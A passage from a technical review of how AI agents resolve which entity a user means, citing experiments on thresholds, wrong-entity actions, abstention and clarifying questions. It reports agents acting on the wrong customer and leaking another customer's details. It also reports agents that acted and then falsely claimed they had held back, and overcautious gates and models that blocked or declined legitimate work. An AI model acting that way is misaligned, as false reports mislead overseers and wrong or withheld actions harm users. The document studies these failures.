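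The threshold that performs best on a sample may do so partly by luck, so the developer should also test it on other labelled data. Huang and colleagues did this by repeatedly splitting their 2,000 payment descriptions in half. Labels that two models agreed on were 96.93% correct on the half used to set the thresholds and 96.79% correct on the other half. Luck in choosing the threshold therefore mattered little, although they had also selected their models and prompts on the same data. Asking models to reason for longer brought no clear gain and took 1.8 to 5.0 times as long.

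Han and colleagues tested the method on 2,572 supplier records arranged in 80 sets of confusingly similar companies. Their baseline compared each new record with only the first record in a profile and accepted matches that scored above 0.5. They then showed models the whole profile and used labelled sets to find a threshold with at least the baseline's precision. On the remaining sets, recall was 1.3 to 2.1 times higher for five of the six models. They detected no loss of precision but could not rule out losses of about 1 to 10 points, depending on the model. Separate thresholds for profiles of different sizes worked no better than a single one.

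These gains started from a low base. For Qwen2.5-32B, the baseline found 14% of the true links, and about a quarter of the links it made were false. Mistral-24B's recall rose only from 1.6% to 2.9%. Matching the baseline's precision was a reasonable way to compare methods, but an agent that cancels orders or sends payments would need much higher precision.

### Where thresholds fail

A threshold can stop working when the share of true matches changes. In the table, the threshold of 0.90 gives 96% precision on the sample but only 80% if one candidate in ten is a match. The agent would need 0.99 to reach 95%, and would then find only 60% of the true matches. If the original scores were calibrated, a developer could correct them with Bayes' theorem by multiplying

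new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds).

A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. The prior odds fall from 400/600 in the sample to 1/9, a sixth as large. Dividing 9 by 6 gives new odds of 1.5 to 1, or a corrected score of 0.60. The correction assumes the non-matches are no harder to tell from matches than before. If the new candidates include more companies called Halden Foods, the developer needs new labels.

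Published tests have the same difficulty. In one of their two tests of namesakes, Jang and colleagues set the threshold on data in which about 73% of pairs matched, then applied it to data in which about 46% did. They warn that this may have made their system accept too many pairs as matches.

Labels can also be wrong or unlike the cases that matter. Huyut had planned to call a model safe if its miss rate for listed people was at most two percentage points higher than the fixed rule's, after allowing for sampling error. All three models passed. Huyut then found that the program that generated the customers had given 21 listed people dates of birth that conflicted with their own list entries. The rule had correctly cleared them under the policy, which made its miss rate look worse. Without those 21, the rule missed nobody who reached this stage, and none of the models passed. A developer who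 labels mostly easy non-matches can also be misled, because a threshold that rejects obviously different companies may still accept namesakes.

Scores can saturate, leaving no room to set a stricter threshold. With sixteen records in the profile, Qwen2.5-32B gave 46% of the true matches and 12% of the namesakes scores so close to 1 that the computer rounded them to exactly 1. Han and colleagues recovered the differences by using the logarithm of the odds, which spread the same cases between 17 and 25. In their linking test, 83% of the model's wrong decisions about groups of eight or more records had scores of at least 0.9999, so thresholds on the ordinary scale could not separate them from the right ones. An agent that samples three answers has a similar problem, since no threshold can separate two cases in which all three answers are "yes".

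Finally, a threshold for accepting matches can't establish that a company is absent. Huang and colleagues recorded "no match" when neither model chose a merchant with enough confidence. Raising the required confidence from 0.80 to 0.86 added 64 of these records, but 40 of them were wrong because an acceptable merchant was on the list. Another 46 were wrong at any threshold, and in 43 of those both models had declined to choose a merchant. An agent that rejects every candidate for Halden Foods can therefore report that it found no reliable match, but it can't conclude from this that the company isn't in the registry.

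## Agent experiments: correct tool calls and citations, wrong entity

An agent that mistakes a namesake for the right entity may act on it immediately. Suresh Babu and Indukuri measured how often this happens on 60 invented office tasks, such as emailing a colleague, moving a meeting or deleting an old document. For each task, the agent received a request, some tools and a small store of people, files, meetings, accounts and tickets. Five models (two Amazon Nova models, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) attempted every task with each of six methods, for a total of 1,800 runs, 300 per method.

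Four of the methods were baselines that required the agent to choose a target and act. In the simplest, the agent acted directly on the request. Two others first filtered out irrelevant tools, and the fourth gave the agent a retrieved list of candidate entities. No agent chose the wrong tool, but the baselines acted on the wrong entity in 24.0% to 26.0% of runs. The rate was 26.0% both with and without the list of candidates, probably because the direct agents could already see the contents of the store. Their errors came from failing to choose correctly between the candidates or failing to notice that they couldn't.

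### A few tasks behind the 26%

The published percentages imply how many tasks of each type there were.

| Type of task | Distinct tasks | Wrong entity, direct agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the request or the store settles which entity the user meant | 5 | 100% |
| The right meeting depends on dates or timing | 8 | 100% |
| Several entities share a name, or one name appears in several systems | 13 | 20% |
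| Document versions, similar accounts, near-duplicates and unambiguous requests | 34 | 0% |

The direct agents made 78 errors in 300 runs. They had to act, and any action counted as an error in the five tasks with no identifiable target, so 25 of the errors were inevitable. Another 40 came from eight calendar tasks, which all five models got wrong, typically by moving an internal "launch sync" meeting instead of the launch event the user meant. The models may share a strong preference for the wrong meeting, or the requests may be more ambiguous than their labels indicate. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

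That leaves 13 errors, such as an email to the wrong Alex, in 65 runs on tasks with shared names. Suresh Babu and Indukuri describe their rates as diagnostic, not as estimates of how often deployed agents make errors, and the 26% depends heavily on which 60 tasks they wrote.

### The cost of the gate

The remaining two methods added the gate described earlier, which checks the target before the tool runs. Let s₁ be the score of the best candidate and s₂ the score of the runner-up. The gate allows the action only if

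s₁ > τ and s₁ − s₂ > δ,

where τ is a minimum score and δ a minimum margin. Suppose τ is 0.8 and δ is 0.2. If the Leeds Halden Foods scores 0.95 and the Bristol firm 0.60, the agent may act. If they score 0.95 and 0.90, it must ask. A minimum score alone would have let the agent act in both cases. In the experiment, prompts told the models to compare the candidates in this way, so the results don't test any particular values of τ and δ.

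With the gate, no run acted on the wrong entity, but the share of tasks completed fell to 31.7%, from 74.0% for the direct agents. The gate prevented errors in 78 runs and lost correct completions in 127, or about 1.6 for every error prevented.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri also report that the gate never triggered an unnecessary question ("0% over-clarification"). They counted a question as unnecessary only if the task was in the unambiguous category. That category excluded requests to edit one of several similar documents, even when the store contained enough information to identify the right one. The gated agents stopped to ask in 205 of the 300 runs, and in 180 of those the agent could in principle have identified the target itself. If those 180 questions counted as unnecessary, the over-clarification rate would be 65% of runs with an identifiable target.

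At least 75 of the 127 lost completions came from tasks involving document versions, similar accounts and near-duplicates, where the direct agents made no errors for the gate to prevent. Tasks with shared names account for at most 52. Calendar and unambiguous tasks account for none, because the direct agents had no correct calendar runs to lose and the gate stopped no unambiguous runs. With a stricter version of the gate, which also required agents to record evidence for their choice, they completed another 17 fewer runs, though there were no errors left to avoid.

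These figures overstate the gate's drawbacks in one respect, because the experiment ended when the agent asked its question, whereas a real user could have answered and let the agent finish. Asking about 1.6 extra questions for each error avoided would be worthwhile before deleting a customer's account, but not before opening a file.

The comparison also combines two changes, the gate and permission to ask questions, because only the gated agents were allowed to ask. An agent that could ask but had no gate might have avoided many of the same errors with fewer questions, but Suresh Babu and Indukuri did not test one.

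### The newest models and hidden namesakes

Today's much stronger models are far more careful when a second candidate is visible to them. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 16 ambiguous requests, such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva when two passengers had that name. Each request called for an action that the agent could not undo. The researchers kept the request the same and varied what the search tool returned. They tested 36 earlier models and the three latest Claude and GPT models available to them in October 2026.

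The table shows how often the agents acted without asking first. This was appropriate in the first row, where only one reservation existed, but in the other rows the agents were guessing.

| What the search returned | Earlier models | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol, GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
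| One of two, from a tool whose description mentions that it returns only the first match | 84% | 38–81% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two matches | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

When the search reported a count of two, the newest models always opened the second reservation before deciding what to do, but the earlier models often didn't. Across all 36 models, agents that had opened it acted in 8% of runs, compared with 74% for those that had not. More cautious agents may be more likely to look in the first place, so looking may not explain the whole difference. But the earlier models also acted much less when the tool listed both reservations, and in that case the researchers determined what was visible.

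*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a similar contrast without tools. Recent Claude, Gemini and GPT models confused similar scientists in 2.5% to 23.9% of 2,925 questions when given only the names. With both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the highest error rate was 0.17%.

A user's assurance can make this error more likely. When the request to the earlier models included "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva" but the search reported two, agents that normally acted reliably canceled the one they could see 78% of the time, up from 65% without the assurance.

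In the second row of the table, the newest models almost always act without asking. This is not a failure of reasoning, because Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent could do better with such a tool. Their proof compares two situations, one with a single Sophia Silva and one with two, in which every search the agent can make returns the same results. The agent chooses each step from what it has seen so far, so after seeing the same things it takes the next step with the same probabilities. By induction, it is equally likely to act before asking in both situations. It can avoid cancelling the wrong reservation only if it also asks when there is just one Sophia Silva.

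The same proof applies to any check that reads only the search results, including Suresh Babu and Indukuri's gate. If the tool returns one namesake and omits the other, the margin condition has no second candidate to compare with the first. Zhao and colleagues tested a simpler check, an instruction telling the agent to ask whenever more than one record fits. When the search reported a count, the instruction cut the earlier models' rate of acting from 54% to 9%. When the search omitted any second reservation, the instruction made most of those models over 20 points less likely to act even when only one reservation existed. With that search, no agent's rates of acting for one and two reservations differed by more than 9 points.

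Existing tools do hide namesakes in this way. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, has a tool that looks up a shop's customers by name and zip code and returns only the first match. No two customers in the original test share both, so the test never exposes this flaw. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 of its tasks and tested 13 earlier models on them. When the tool returned the wrong customer first, the agents changed that customer's records or used their payment method in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without questioning whose account it was. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol, which attempted 40 of the tasks, did so in about a fifth of conversations.

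A better lookup tool helped more than listing the candidates did. With a tool that returned every match, the earlier models changed the wrong account in about 4% of conversations, averaged over both orders of the customers. But they read both profiles to tell the customers apart, and in 30% of conversations revealed the other customer's details to the user. Hiding part of each address led the agents to read out both street names and ask which was right. The best tool required the user's street and returned an account only if the street matched. With it, the agents changed no wrong accounts, leaked no details, and completed 66.5% of the tasks, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had the name.

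The street is an independent identifier here. The test assumed that users knew their street and gave it truthfully, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a real shop would also need to verify who is asking.

They also surveyed 418 lookup tools, using a language model to read the source code. About 40% of the tools for general use that limit how many results they return gave no sign that more records might exist. Nearly all of these return at least ten records, so an agent would see both Sophia Silvas but could still miss the right company among 20 called Halden Foods.

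### Citations that support the wrong company

Research agents can make a similar error without changing any records. For *Attribute or Abstain* (2026), Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed wrote AfriBizClaims, a test of 150 questions about companies in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Senegal and Mozambique. 84 were requests for companies of a certain kind, such as logistics firms in Kenya, 42 were about a particular real company, and 24 were about companies that did not exist.

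They compared three systems that used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. One answered from passages that BM25 found in a fixed collection of pages, and another answered from the top five results of a web search. The third was Konexium, a multi-step agent that plans its searches, crawls company websites and runs checks before it reports a fact. Gibba founded Konexium, which had not yet launched.

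The two simpler systems reported nothing about any of the 24 invented companies. The pages they cited supported about 98% of their claims. For the real companies in the test, web search correctly answered 78% of the questions that public pages could answer, and BM25 answered 63%.

Konexium answered none of the 66 questions about named companies. It had no procedure for checking an individual named company, and in 45 cases it never began a search. In the other 21 it ran a general search, and in 20 of those it reported companies the user had not asked about. Five of those 20 questions were about invented companies, and Konexium substituted real ones. When asked about the fictitious Benue Crestline Agro Industries, it returned 17 other firms. It never researched the other 19 invented companies, so the lack of results for them doesn't show that it recognised them as fictitious.

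Konexium's checks missed these errors because they assessed each candidate company's identity, country and sources separately from other candidates, without comparing the company with the name in the question. Nearly all the substitutes that Gibba and colleagues examined were consulting, outsourcing or company-registration firms. Gibba and colleagues suggest that Konexium treated a question like "Is X registered and operating in Nigeria?" as a request for such firms. A real registration service in Nigeria could then pass every check, even if the question named a different company.

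Konexium's result reflects a basic design fault in one product, so it is weak evidence about multi-step agents in general. Gibba and colleagues call their findings about such agents hypotheses. The simpler systems' perfect record on invented companies may also overstate their reliability. The researchers had checked that the invented names matched no company in a web search, so those systems never had to reject a close namesake. They did confuse some real firms, and five of a sample of 19 of their errors involved similar names on directory pages. One answer about Dana Pharmaceuticals cited a list that named Dana Drugs Limited.

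Mandara and Mohamed checked the citations for 102 claims by hand, without knowing which system had made them. They had the question, the answer, the cited page, and written instructions to count a claim as an error if it concerned a company other than the one in the question. They still marked 18 such claims as supported, because the page did describe the other company. By their labels, 97% of Konexium's claims in the sample were correct, but only 50% were correct under the written rule.

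The two reviewers agreed with an AI judge, GPT-6.1 sol, on 76 of the 102 claims, which is about what one would expect by chance, since they had given 95% of the claims the same label. They also approved a wrong-company claim that the researchers had planted as a test. Gibba and colleagues report the human review as a failed check. A second AI judge, from Anthropic, agreed with the first on all but two claims, though both worked from the same written rule. One small review can't establish how often people make this mistake, but it shows that a reviewer can see the question and still judge the claim only against the cited page.

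Many citation checks take only a claim and a page as input and decide whether the page supports the claim. If an agent cites the Bristol record for the claim that Halden Foods has dissolved, such a check will approve the citation whether the user asked about the Bristol company or the Leeds one, because it doesn't receive the question. A more capable checker with the same input would make the same mistake because it would lack the same information, just as no agent can detect a namesake that its tools don't show.

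To catch the error, a checker needs to decide separately whether the page supports the claim and whether it describes the company the user meant. It also needs the user's original request. If the agent has rewritten the question as "Is Halden Foods in Bristol still trading?", a checker that sees only that version will find no mismatch. Gibba and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluations measure both whether an answer concerns the right entity and whether the citation supports the answer.

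### Searches that continue after the wrong turn

An agent that runs many searches has more chances to notice a mistaken identity, but it may also gather more material about the wrong person. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) examined 1,243 failed searches by eight open-weight models and assigned each failure a single main cause. In 11.3% of them, the agent had found a relevant fact but attached it to the wrong target. This category includes confused namesakes as well as other errors, such as reversed relationships and wrong dates. The most common cause, at 27.2%, was mishandling the candidates, for example by settling on one that matched only the most striking clues. Mistaken identity could therefore account for more or less than 11.3% of the failures.

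One of their cases shows how the categories overlap. A question described an unnamed person who had an economics degree and had faced insults on social media. The agent found a snippet from a crossword website that mentioned a South Sudanese economist. It searched for South Sudanese economists, settled on a real one and used that person's name in its next queries. It then wrongly gave the economist's surname as the answer. Liang and colleagues classified the failure as reliance on an unverified source, although the result was a mistaken identity. The sequence closely resembles what Beránek calls apparent verification, in which a guess shapes the searches that seem to confirm it.

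The agents made an average of 16.7 more tool calls after the decisive error. In a quarter of the failures, the correct answer appeared in the pages they retrieved, usually by the time they made the error. The sample contains only failed searches, so it can't show how often agents notice such mistakes and recover. Only one annotator labelled each case, starting from a language model's suggestions.

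An early mistake can also invalidate later work that is otherwise sound. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, describes an agent that saw the label "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" and wrongly inferred that the company Arcturus Digital had a customer record. Four later checks of invoices and payments failed because none of the invoices or payments belonged to a customer with that name.

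Whether contrary evidence corrects an agent depends on the model. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) tested four open-weight models on questions they had answered wrongly from memory. Each model was given its wrong answer as its own earlier reply, along with passages that contained the right answer. For three of the models, the earlier reply lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points compared with the passages alone. Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73% to 57%, and to 40% when a user insisted that the wrong answer was right.

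Agents did much better when given the decisive passage directly in their context than when they had to find the evidence themselves. Pagadala and colleagues placed a page with the right answer at the top of the first search results, but the two agents they tested opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. An agent that has picked the wrong Halden Foods could therefore have the Leeds record in its results and never open it.

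One of the 132 responses in this part of the study involved a mistaken identity. The question was who had written an article about a certain researcher, and the supplied passages included a biography of the researcher with the name missing. The model, Qwen3.5, took the biography to be about the person it had named in its earlier answer. It noted that the institutions in the biography didn't fit the question, concluded that the user had phrased the question badly, and repeated its answer. This single case shows how an agent can explain away a conflict, but it isn't evidence that agents often do.

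Those passages contradicted the earlier answer, so the test is easier than most cases of mistaken identity, where the details about the wrong company are consistent. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) reports that search agents often detected factual errors in a question more easily than ambiguous names, probably because only the factual errors conflict with what the agents retrieve. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports more generally that agents sometimes answer a question with true evidence about a slightly different one. Telling an agent to check its evidence against the exact question reduced this but did not eliminate it.

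A general reminder to be careful may even work less well than starting again. Liang and colleagues retried the failed searches of one model, Kimi-K2.6, on a separate set of questions. Restarting the search corrected 9.4% of the failures. Resuming at the point of the error with an instruction to reconsider carefully corrected 5.6%, perhaps because the agent's earlier reasoning was still in its context. Resuming at the same point with specific advice about what to check corrected 17.4%. The failures were of many kinds, but the result suggests that an agent unsure which Halden Foods it has found should search again from the user's own words, or look for a fact that separates the two firms, instead of rereading its notes on the Bristol one.

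## Abstention experiments: when agents decline or ask

An agent that has searched again may still be unsure which Halden Foods the user meant. It can act on its best candidate, ask the user or decline to choose. The best option depends on how likely that candidate is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do.

### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the agent has the right company, L the cost of acting on the wrong one and a the cost of asking. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, because the agent pays L only when it is wrong. Asking costs a either way. The agent should therefore act only if (1 − p)L is less than a, which means

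p > 1 − a/L.

This is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who worked out when a character-reading machine should reject a character instead of guessing. Suppose we assign a loss of 2 to asking, 5 to opening the wrong web page and 100 to deleting the wrong record. The agent then needs a match probability above 0.60 to open the page and above 0.98 to delete the record. The Leeds record with the rarer name had a match probability of 0.88. Opening its page has an expected loss of 0.6, which is less than the loss from asking, so asking first would waste the user's time. Deleting it has an expected loss of 12, six times the loss from asking, so the agent should ask first.

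A single abstention threshold for every tool would be too strict for tools that read data or too lax for tools that delete it. The gate that Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested eliminated actions on the wrong entity but also prevented many correct completions. Chow's rule gives the conditions under which that tradeoff is worthwhile.

The rule assumes that the user's answer always exposes a wrong match. If it does so only with probability q, the bar falls to 1 − a/(qL). With q at 0.5, the bar for deleting a record is 0.96. If nobody can answer because the agent is working overnight, it must compare acting with waiting, and a becomes the harm caused by the delay.

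### Errors that pass the bar

Requiring a higher match score before an agent acts makes it act less often but more accurately. Its coverage is the share of requests it acts on, and its risk is the share of those actions that are wrong. A risk–coverage curve plots one against the other as the required score changes. If wrong matches nearly always score lower than right ones, the agent can avoid most errors by declining or asking about a few requests.

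Language models' confidence is seldom a very good guide to whether their factual answers are right. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong on 25% of questions and whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of its right answers. With an AUC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in published studies, the model would still have to withhold about 28% of them.

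Confident errors are harder still to remove. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests and gives 600 of its matches a score of at least 0.98. Thirty of those matches are wrong namesakes, each with a score of 0.99. If the agent applies the bar for deleting records, it acts on all 600 matches, and 5% of its actions are wrong. If each mistake carries a loss of 100, the average loss per action is 5, which is more than the loss from asking a question. A bar above 0.99 would stop these errors, but it would also block every correct match with a score of 0.99 or less. Under Chow's rule, such a bar is justified only when the loss from a mistake is more than 100 times the loss from a question.

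A wrong match can score this high because the search left out the right company. Yona and colleagues recommend that models include their uncertainty in the answer instead of either answering without qualification or not answering. They acknowledge that this doesn't help when the model is confident and wrong.

### Three reasons for doubt

An agent with a justifiably low score still has to work out why it is low, because different causes call for different responses.

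| Situation | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Several plausible entities | Two food wholesalers in Leeds are called Halden Foods | Ask the user something that separates them |
| No such entity in the index | The wholesaler is a sole trader, and the registry lists only companies | Report that this registry has no match, and search elsewhere |
| Too little evidence about the one candidate | The only Halden Foods record gives no city | Look up the missing detail |

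In the earlier examples, a second company that fitted every detail lowered the match probability to 0.45, and a missing city lowered it to 0.29. An agent with a threshold of 0.5 would reject both matches without distinguishing the two cases. Asking "Which of these do you mean?" would help in the first case but could mislead the user if the right company isn't on the list.

When the stakes are low, the agent may not need to ask. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) gives the example of a question about what Peter Cusack is known for. One source describes a musician and another describes a rugby league player. An answer could describe both men. Suresh Babu and Indukuri likewise suggest that an agent might return several candidates when the task only involves reading.

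### "No match" as an answer

Researchers in entity linking treat the second case as a separate task called NIL prediction. The system must either link a mention to an entry in the index or return NIL, meaning no entry is correct. A NIL result does not show whether the entity exists outside the index.

*Neural Entity Linking* (2020), a survey, lists four common methods for deciding when not to link a name to an entity. The simplest returns NIL when the search finds no candidates, which works only if the missing entity has no namesakes in the index. *Learn to Not Link* (2023) gives the example of Peter Blackburn, a journalist who has no entry in English Wikipedia but shares his name with other people who do. A search for him finds several wrong candidates, so this method would not return NIL.

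The second method returns NIL when the best score is below a threshold, which assumes that scores mean the same thing on new data. *USFD at KBP 2011* (2012) describes an early system with a threshold learned from 2010 training data. Its NIL predictor was 78% accurate on 2010 data but only 68% on 2009 data. The same researchers also tried returning NIL when the top two scores were too close. That rule confuses ambiguity with absence, because it returns NIL for two strong candidates even if one of them is right. Like the margin in Suresh Babu and Indukuri's gate, it can also accept a wrong candidate that has no close competitor.

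One of the other two methods adds NIL to the candidate list, and the other trains a separate classifier to accept or reject the top candidate. Both depend on training examples where the right entity is missing but a convincing namesake is present.

### Candidate sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction replaces the single best match with a set of candidates that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the procedure. To apply it to entity resolution, a developer would take past requests for which the right entity is known and record how badly that entity scored on each, for instance as 1 minus its match score.

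With 99 past requests and a target of 90%, the developer sorts the 99 values from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. If that value is 0.35, the set for a new request contains every candidate with a match score of at least 0.65. If the new request resembles the old ones, the value for its right entity is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 values, so at least 90% of the time it ranks in the first 90 and the set includes the right entity.

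The size of a conformal prediction set helps the agent decide whether to ask or decline. Several candidates are a reason to ask the user, while an empty set means that the case is too unusual to classify, as *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. A fixed list of the top three might also contain the right entity 90% of the time, but *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) points out that such a list, unlike a conformal set, doesn't let the user choose the error rate in advance. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) found that stricter error targets produced larger sets and that better models needed smaller ones.

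The method assumes that old and new requests are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical pattern. This assumption fails if users start asking about smaller companies or if the registry gains many new namesakes. The guarantee is also an average over all requests. If one request in nine involves a shared name, 90% coverage overall could mean 95% for unique names and only 50% for shared ones. The average also covers sets of all sizes, so a set with one candidate does not necessarily have a 90% chance of being right.

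The right entity must also be among the retrieved candidates. Ning and colleagues' top ten results missed the right paper for about one shared name in eight, so no set drawn from those results could contain the right paper for 90% of shared names.

### How often models decline

These methods need a score that the developer can inspect. Many experiments instead test whether a model declines on its own. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some rest on a false premise, some omit a necessary detail and others leave the user's intention unclear. The researchers counted a response as an abstention if it expressed doubt, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem.

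The 20 models abstained on anywhere from nearly none to nearly all of these questions, depending on the dataset, and larger Llama models abstained hardly more often than small ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were based on. These two models often gave a definite answer even after expressing uncertainty in their written reasoning. An instruction describing when to abstain helped but didn't solve the problem.

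Those models date from early 2025 or before. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that later leading models still abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. It also finds that a model can recognise that something is missing and answer anyway. An agent whose reasoning notes that two companies may be called Halden Foods won't necessarily ask which one the user meant.

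Prompting a model to decline more often can make it decline questions it could answer well. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) tested 13 models with a prompt that included an example of an unanswerable question. Adding the example made the models decline 272 answerable questions that they had previously answered. Their earlier answers to those questions had an average F1 of 0.70, nearly as high as the 0.75 for the questions they still answered.

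Tests with invented names come closer to the case of a missing company. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real names into 62,411 terms and entities, such as the "Delta Air train crash", that appeared nowhere in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then tested 23 models without a search tool. Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to abstain on 9% of questions about whether an invented entity existed, but on 31% of those about what it was and 28% of those about its location.

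The difference matters because most requests presuppose that the entity exists, as "Is Halden Foods still trading?" does. An agent could check that separately first. Jung and Gonen note that web search often helps models abstain, probably because it finds nothing under the invented name. Search would help less if a real company had a similar name, and the test of invented African companies also avoided close namesakes.

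Some models also appeared reliable partly because they were overcautious. Llama 3.1 8B was among the best at rejecting invented names, but it abstained relatively often on common, real ones. A refusal can also contain a mistaken identity. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found false information about related things in 17% of them. In one, the model correctly doubted the Delta Air train crash but then described another incident that was also false.

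### How often agents hold back

Agents have more opportunities to notice a problem, but they can also do damage before noticing it. For *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 263 pairs of tasks for agents with tools. In each pair, one version was safe to carry out. The other had a single change, such as an ambiguous instruction or conflicting evidence, that meant the agent should refuse or ask. A model got credit for a pair only if it handled both versions correctly, so always acting or always refusing would score zero.

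Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, succeeded on 59.5% of the pairs. The highest score was 53.3% on pairs in which the change made the requested action ambiguous. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of the tasks they should not have carried out.

An agent following Chow's rule would be more cautious when its actions change something, but Liu and colleagues did not find this pattern. The models correctly held back on 58.5% of unsafe tasks that involved changing data or sending something, and on 61.8% of those that asked only for information. When the problem emerged during the task, 74% of failures occurred after the agent had seen the evidence. In 2.6% of all runs where the agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed to have held back.

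The latest models, which Liu and colleagues did not test, do better in at least one situation. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, they always asked before acting when the search returned both passengers called Sophia Silva. They ask less consistently when the user has left something out. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents on computer tasks for simulated users who didn't state all their requirements. On tasks where the user asked for information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question 23.0% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 did so 11.8% of the time, and no other model exceeded 5%.

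An agent can choose the right item without asking the question needed to identify it. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents chose items on websites for users whose requests could refer to more than one thing. Four models chose the right item in 78 of 112 runs. The researchers reviewed the information each agent had when it chose. In 69 of the 78 successes, at least two items that required different choices were still plausible. The agent had received an answer that identified the right item in only three of the successes.

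### Scores that reward guessing

A test that scores only the final result counts those 69 choices as successes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of scoring teaches models to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

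They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated level, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. When t is 0.9, the deduction is nine points. This is a form of Chow's rule. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses one point (a = 1) and a wrong answer loses 1/(1 − t) points (L = 1/(1 − t)), so the rule's confidence threshold is t.

The arithmetic shows that a model optimised for such tests should guess, but not how much of the guessing in real models comes from this incentive. Kirichenko and colleagues provide some direct evidence. They compared versions of one model, Tülu 3, saved at successive stages of training, and found that abstention became worse after the stage that rewarded answers that a program verified as correct.

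Later results suggest the effect is avoidable. Liu and colleagues found that newer Claude and Gemini models correctly held back more often than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at completing tasks but worse at holding back. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a different reward improved abstention. More reasoning isn't always harmful either. In Jung and Gonen's tests, GPT-OSS 20B described fewer invented entities as real at a medium reasoning setting than at a low one, although the comparison leaves out runs that ended without an answer.

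Yona and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that models may be unable to distinguish many of their errors from their right answers. If so, better scoring would move a model along its risk–coverage curve without improving the curve. The model would avoid more errors only by also withholding many right answers, which developers are often unwilling to accept.

Kalai and colleagues' theory also leaves out much of entity resolution, because they judge an answer by the prompt alone. They acknowledge that some errors depend on context the model never received, as when a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. A question about Halden Foods that doesn't mention Leeds has the same problem. A benchmark could penalise an answer about the wrong company only if its designers recorded which one the user meant, and it would have to reward asking when the agent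 couldn't tell from the request.

### Questions that separate the candidates

A clarifying question is useful if the answer rules out some of the candidates. Suresh Babu and Indukuri advise that the agent ask whether the user means Alex Chen from the launch team or Alex Kumar from customer success, rather than only "Which Alex do you mean?", so that the user can see what distinguishes the two.

Suppose a customer mentions Halden Foods and is equally likely to mean any of four companies with that name. All are food wholesalers, two are in Leeds and two in Bristol, and each is on a different street. Asking about the sector leaves all four, asking for the city leaves two and asking for the street leaves one, so the answers provide 0, 1 and 2 bits of information. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trains agents to choose questions using this kind of measure.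 The most informative question isn't always the best one to ask, because a customer may know the city but not the street.

Agents often ask about the wrong thing. Of the 609 questions that agents asked in *PersonaCUABench*, only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and the rest had nothing to do with any requirement. The answers can also mislead agents. The simulated user contradicted the task in 9% of its replies, and agents that received such a reply scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others.

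*AM-Bench* (2026) shows how much the wording of agents' requests for clarification can vary. One agent told the user that there was no concrete goal and asked for one. Another, which had to filter bank transactions, asked which company's transactions to find and where to save the results, so the user would know exactly what to supply.

Agents also tend to ask late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran three models on office tasks with missing information and gave them a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work and Sonnet's came 50% of the way through. An agent that waits that long may already have collected accounts and directors' names for the wrong Halden Foods.

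An agent shouldn't always offer a list of candidates. In Zhao and colleagues' shop, a list would reveal other customers' details, so the agent should ask for the street without suggesting any answers.

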